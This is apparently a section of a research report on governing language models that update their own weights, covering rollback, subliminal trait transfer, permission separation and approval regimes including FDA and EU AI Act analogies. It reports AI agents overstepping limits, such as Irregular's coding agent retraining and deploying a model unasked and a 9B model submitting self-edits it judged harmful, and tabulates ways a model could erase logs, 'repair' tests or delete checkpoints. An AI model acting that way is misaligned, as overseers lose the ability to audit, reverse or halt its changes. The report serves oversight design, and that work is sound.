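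Having a language model check the filtered plans as well didn't help. It removed only one plan in 1,200, and students trained on the remainder still chose destruction first 41.8% of the time. Results varied between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% without the extra check. The students mostly obeyed, though, when a task explicitly forbade destruction.

### Retraining on old logs

A restored model comes from the same weights as the faulty version it replaces, and subliminal transfer has usually been strongest between models with a shared origin like this. It therefore seems safest to filter training text by which version wrote it as well as by what it contains. Text from users and outside documents can stay.

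To replay updates 4 to 10 in SEAL, the operator can reuse the original passages, but the restored model should write new self-edits. The model wrote the saved ones after the bad third update, so training on them could bring back some of the fault. If nobody knows when the fault began, the operator has to go back to the last version that passed a test capable of detecting it.

*OpenLoopEvolve* (2026) revises an agent's working procedure without changing its weights. When performance degrades, it returns to the previous version and sets aside only the records that triggered the rollback, so it may reuse others from the same batch. For weight updates, the experiments on subliminal learning suggest that this would keep too much of the batch.

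Other ways of cleaning the data look no more reliable. *Mechanist* (2026) reports that a Qwen3.5-9B student became less safe after training only on an unsafe teacher's safe answers. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites work in which a teacher's attitudes survived a paraphrase of the entire dataset and crossed between model families.

The faulty version shouldn't score new training text either. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, student models became misaligned even when they wrote all their own answers and a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability of each token. The transfer was stronger than when students trained on text the teacher had written.

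It's unclear how much of this would happen after a real rollback. Researchers deliberately gave the teachers in these experiments strong traits, and no one appears to have retrained a restored model on the logs of a self-update that went wrong. Some faults may not transfer at all. When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to destroy things only after a trigger phrase, its students didn't inherit the behavior, although the teacher had also learned it less thoroughly.

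### Evidence that rollback works

Researchers have mainly tested whether rollback copies files correctly. Liu and colleagues compared billions of stored codes after their updates, and Miles verifies checksums before it loads changed weights. These checks show that the correct values can be restored, but they don't measure what happens to a service after a harmful update.

Rollback is more often recommended as a safety measure than tested. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises keeping an agent's skills under version control so that people can restore any earlier state, but says that production systems should exclude weight-level self-modification. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* calls for rollback to be a tested recovery procedure, but its simulations measure how often harmful updates get past its acceptance rule. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*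 (2026) recommends checking behaviour again after a recovery. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports that a survey of self-improving language-model agents found the evidence strongest for deciding which updates to admit and for containing them locally, and weakest for repairing what later versions inherit.

Researchers could run a fuller test with existing tools. They could plant a known fault in a model, let it work for a day with memory and real tools in a closed environment, and then restore the old weights. They could run the safety tests on the restored model with that day's notes and caches still in place, and again after retraining it on that day's logs. They could then compare both sets of results with those of a copy that never had the fault.

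## Who should approve an update that the model proposed?

A rollback can't undo what a faulty version has already done, so a person or program that the model can't influence should approve each update before it takes effect. People should decide in advance which kinds of update software may approve on its own, and they should review all the others.

### Why the model shouldn't hold every permission

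All of the controls described so far stop working if the model that proposes an update can also change the control. This doesn't require any intention to escape oversight. Here are some invented but ordinary ways it could happen:

| Permission | Safeguard at risk | How the model could undo it by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the log | The record of each update | It deletes old files to free disk space |
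| Read the test questions | The acceptance test | The questions end up in its training text |
| Change the test program | The acceptance test | It "repairs" a test that keeps failing |
| Change the training settings | Limits on rank and size | It raises a limit that stopped a job with an error |
| Delete checkpoints | Rollback | It clears out large files that nothing seems to use |
| Deploy new weights | All of the tests | It finishes the repair it was asked to make |

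The coding agent in Irregular's experiment had the training tools, the weights and the means to deploy a new model, and it used all three.

An operator can divide the work instead:

1. The model saves a proposed update in a folder that no serving machine reads.
2. A separate program, running under an account the model can't use, measures the weight difference, runs the tests and writes the log.
3. An approver signs the cryptographic hash of the exact weights that the program tested.
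4. The serving machines load only weights with a valid signature.

If anyone changes a weight after the test, the machines don't load the file. The approver can also keep the outside copy of the log's latest hash, since the approver has no access to the log itself.

Another AI model could help with the second step, but it shouldn't run on the weights under review. In Irregular's system, every later run of the coding agent also used the retrained model. If a reviewing agent had used that checkpoint too, the first bad update to be approved would have changed the reviewer of the next one. A reviewer that runs on the fixed reference model avoids this, though it may miss some of the same problems as the proposing model.

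*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) looks at coding agents inside AI companies. It defines loss of control as being unable to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes to code, infrastructure, evaluation or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a company could lose control of a model that passes every safety test, because nobody is in a position to stop its changes.

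### The restrictions in Fan and colleagues' sessions

The direct-editing experiments by Fan and colleagues are an example of a set of restrictions in practice. The researchers explain only some of their choices, so the last column is partly a judgement.

| Restriction | What it prevents | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No gradients or optimisers | Ordinary training | A valid experiment |
| No loading of models, new processes or GPU | Running the model outside the counted requests | A valid experiment, with some safety value |
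| No network | Fetching answers or other weights, and sending data out | Both |
| No edits to the input embedding, final normalisation or output layer | Changing how tokens enter the network or how scores leave it | A valid experiment |
| No rescaling of a whole matrix by a constant | Imitating a change in a sampling setting | A valid experiment |
| No new matrix shapes, and no infinite or undefined values | Files that the software can't run properly | Basic reliability |
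| Reserved test problems | Choosing an edit to suit the test | Both |

The rule on rescaling concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. If token $v$ has score $\ell_v$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is proportional to $e^{\ell_v/T}$. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving $T$. With two possible tokens, scores of 2 and 1, and a temperature of 1, the model picks the first token 73% of the time. Doubling the scores raises this to 88%. An operator can get the same result by halving the temperature, so an edit that only doubled the scores would be poor evidence that a model can improve its own weights.

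The bans on particular edits do little for safety. The 9B model's edit complied with all of them and still cut the model's accuracy to zero. A model could also use the researchers' helper function to weaken its own refusals without touching the blocked layers. The reserved problems are more useful, but they test only mathematics.

Some of the rules were also weaker than limits on access. The software searched the text of the code for forbidden operations before running it, which can miss code that reaches the same operation in an unusual way. The published procedure rejects any constant multiple of the old matrix, so a rescaled matrix with one other change would seem to pass. In the repair task, the model could have opened the clean weights and the record of the damage, though it opened neither.

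The rule against edits that make the model stop thinking early regardless of the problem existed only in the instructions. No simple check of the weights can enforce it, and it matters because the model's successful edits worked largely by helping it finish its answers.

Submitting whatever edit is on disk by default would also be wrong for a model in public use, because a session that ran out of time could submit an edit that nobody had decided to keep. A deployed system should keep the old weights unless someone approves the new ones. Fan and colleagues say that a person should confirm every new version a model makes of itself before anyone uses it.

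### Irregular's recommendations

Irregular recommends controls over both whether an agent may modify the model and how the resulting model is evaluated and approved. People usually tell agents what outcome they want and leave the method open, so someone who asks an agent to fix a failing application often hasn't said whether the agent may retrain the model behind it.

To control the first decision, an operator can state in the task that the weights are out of scope, and can also deny the agent's account permission to write to them. Denying permission is more dependable because it doesn't rely on how the agent reads the instruction. When a task does need training, the agent can ask for access for that one job.

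Approval is harder when several services share a model. In the kelp experiment, the application's owner could reasonably have approved a version that translated queries better. But the update also changed the model for every other service and agent on the same checkpoint, so their owners had a stake in the decision too. An operator could avoid much of this problem by storing the kelp update in an adapter that only the application loads, so that the owner would be approving a change to one service. The adapter could still contain secrets from its training data.

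### Should a person approve every update?

A person can notice things that an automatic test wasn't designed to measure. The 9B model wrote that its changes "made things worse or had no effect", then submitted them anyway. Anyone who read that sentence would have rejected the edit without knowing anything about the model's weights. A person can also ask whether anybody wanted the update.

A person can't judge an update by looking at the weights, so the reviewer's decision is only as good as the evidence submitted with the update. If the proposing model writes the only summary, the reviewer is relying on the model's understanding of its own edit. The reviewer needs the original request, the source of the training data, and test results from a program the model doesn't control.

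Tallam offers a rough way to decide which parts of an agent need the most oversight. The score for each part is

$$g=\frac{\mu\,c\,(1-r)}{o+\varepsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is how often it changes, $c$ how strongly it affects everything else, $r$ how easily people can reverse a change and $o$ how easily they can observe one. The small number $\varepsilon$, here 0.05, prevents division by zero. For weights, Tallam uses $\mu=0.2$, $c=1$, $r=0.1$ and $o=0.15$, which gives 0.90. For a text file in which the agent describes itself, the score is only 0.02, even though the file changes five times as often, because people can easily read it and change it back. These numbers are illustrations, not measurements, and a reliable checkpoint would raise $r$ for the weights considerably. Still, they fit Tallam's view that weight changes need checkpoints, behavioural tests and approval from outside the model.

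Tallam also argues that review has to keep pace with the deepest part of the agent that is changing, because late corrections work less well. In a small experiment, an agent received a new self-description that told it to be decisive, and it built up memories while following it. Restoring the old description afterwards left much of the change in place. On a scale of how strongly its answers showed the decisive style, the agent scored 2.0 originally, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so

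$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=68\%$$

of the shift remained. The experiment used five tasks and another model as the judge, and it didn't change any weights. It does suggest that approving an update before use is safer than reviewing it a month later.

The main objection to human approval is the number of updates. At 45 seconds for each self-edit, a single copy of SEAL running continuously could propose 1,920 updates a day. If a careful review takes half an hour, reviewing them all would take 960 hours, or 120 people working eight-hour shifts. One person reviewing them all in an eight-hour shift would have 15 seconds for each and would presumably approve nearly everything.

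Models already approve some of their own changes to code. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, MiniMax had its M2.7 model improve another model's coding performance over more than 100 rounds. M2.7 changed the code, tested the result and decided by itself whether to keep each change. In the company's wider research work, people stepped in only for critical decisions. MiniMax reports a 30% gain from the rounds on its internal tests. The rounds changed code rather than weights, but asking a person to approve each one would have removed much of the benefit.

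The argument that there are too many updates for people to approve is weaker when updates don't have to take effect immediately. If a model trained once a night, a person would have one update to approve each morning. With test-time training, however, people can approve only the procedure, not each update.

Reviewing a random sample is another compromise, although it mostly catches common problems. Suppose that ten of a month's updates are harmful and a reviewer examines 5% of all updates. The chance that the sample includes at least one harmful update is

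$$1-0.95^{10}\approx40\%,$$

and the reviewer still has to recognise it.

### Approving a class of updates in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem with software that changes after they authorise it. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

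If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application each time. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) notes that this may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. For example, a company whose software looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release each new version only if it passes a fixed test on reserved images. Using the same software to look for tumours would need separate authorisation.

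The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is final guidance that follows an earlier final version from December 2024. It covers the FDA's main routes to market. It also explains when a modification still requires a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance doesn't create legally enforceable duties.

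The European Union's AI Act contains a similar idea for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring. After a substantial modification, these systems normally need a new conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the law's requirements. Under Article 43(4) of the Act as adopted in 2024, a change to a system that keeps learning after release doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Article 15(4) also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs of such a system influence its later inputs, which is also a risk for models that train on text they wrote themselves.

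The Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect in stages, and updating its own weights doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. Providers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, so the Act is a precedent for describing changes in advance, but not always for having an outsider approve them.

An operator could write a similar plan for a company assistant that uses SEAL to learn from product manuals:

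- **Permitted updates:** rank-8 adapters on named matrices, stored in separate files and trained only on self-edits about manuals from an approved folder.
- **Tests:** better answers on reserved questions about the manuals, and a refusal rate that is demonstrably no more than one point below the reference model's.
- **Expiry:** after 50 updates or 30 days, whichever comes first, a person reviews the total change and decides whether to renew the plan.
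- **Everything else:** the software keeps the old weights and asks a person.

Under this plan, software could approve a routine update within minutes. A person would decide whether to approve a direct edit to the model's timing parameters or a training job that started from a bug report.

The expiry rule exists because small permitted changes can add up to behaviour that nobody authorised, even when each one looks reasonable. Tallam calls this *compositional drift*.

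The analogy with medical software has limits. A stroke detector has one purpose, so experts can list most of the ways a new version might fail. A general assistant has far more possible behaviours, and updates permitted under a plan for manuals might change other behaviours that the plan barely covers. It seems sensible to start with narrow plans and widen them only after the operator has seen many updates of the same kind.

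### When a test before release no longer describes the model

Safety testing before release depends on users getting the model that the developer tested. In a 2026 opinion column in the Indian newspaper Mint, a technology lawyer argues that this no longer holds once models keep learning, because a test then shows only what the model could do on the day of the test. Regulators also use a model's size or training compute as a rough guide to its capabilities. A small model that keeps learning could become much more capable than its size suggests while staying below regulators' thresholds.

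A test before release still provides the reference model against which people can measure later versions, so the lawyer goes too far in concluding that the current approach to evaluating risk will no longer be useful. But the result of that test isn't evidence that the hundredth update is safe, so testing has to continue for as long as the weights change.

To decide who is responsible for those later tests, the column proposes dividing liability as the law does for electricity, where the supplier's responsibility ends at the meter. The developer would have to build safeguards that survive continued learning. After that, whoever deploys the model would be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they had taken.

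Strict liability would give deployers a strong reason to control approvals, but responsibility is harder to divide here than it is for electricity. Shao and colleagues' models began refusing less often because of the self-training method itself, without anyone choosing harmful data. If a developer supplied both the model and such a method, it would be odd to blame the customer for the result. A hospital or law firm may also lack the test sets and staff to detect such a change. The developer could provide the tests and the reference model, while the deployer decides which updates its work needs.

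It is unclear whether any frontier developer's published safety framework covers updates that a deployed model makes to itself. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement as a capability, mainly meaning how much a model could speed up or automate AI research. A model could be well below the framework's threshold for that capability and still stop refusing harmful requests after a week of small updates. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which used public documents to study a typical AI company's coding agents, also points to gaps in how published frameworks handle responsibility for governance. A framework that requires new tests after a major change could in principle cover self-updates, but it would have to specify how many small changes add up to a major one.
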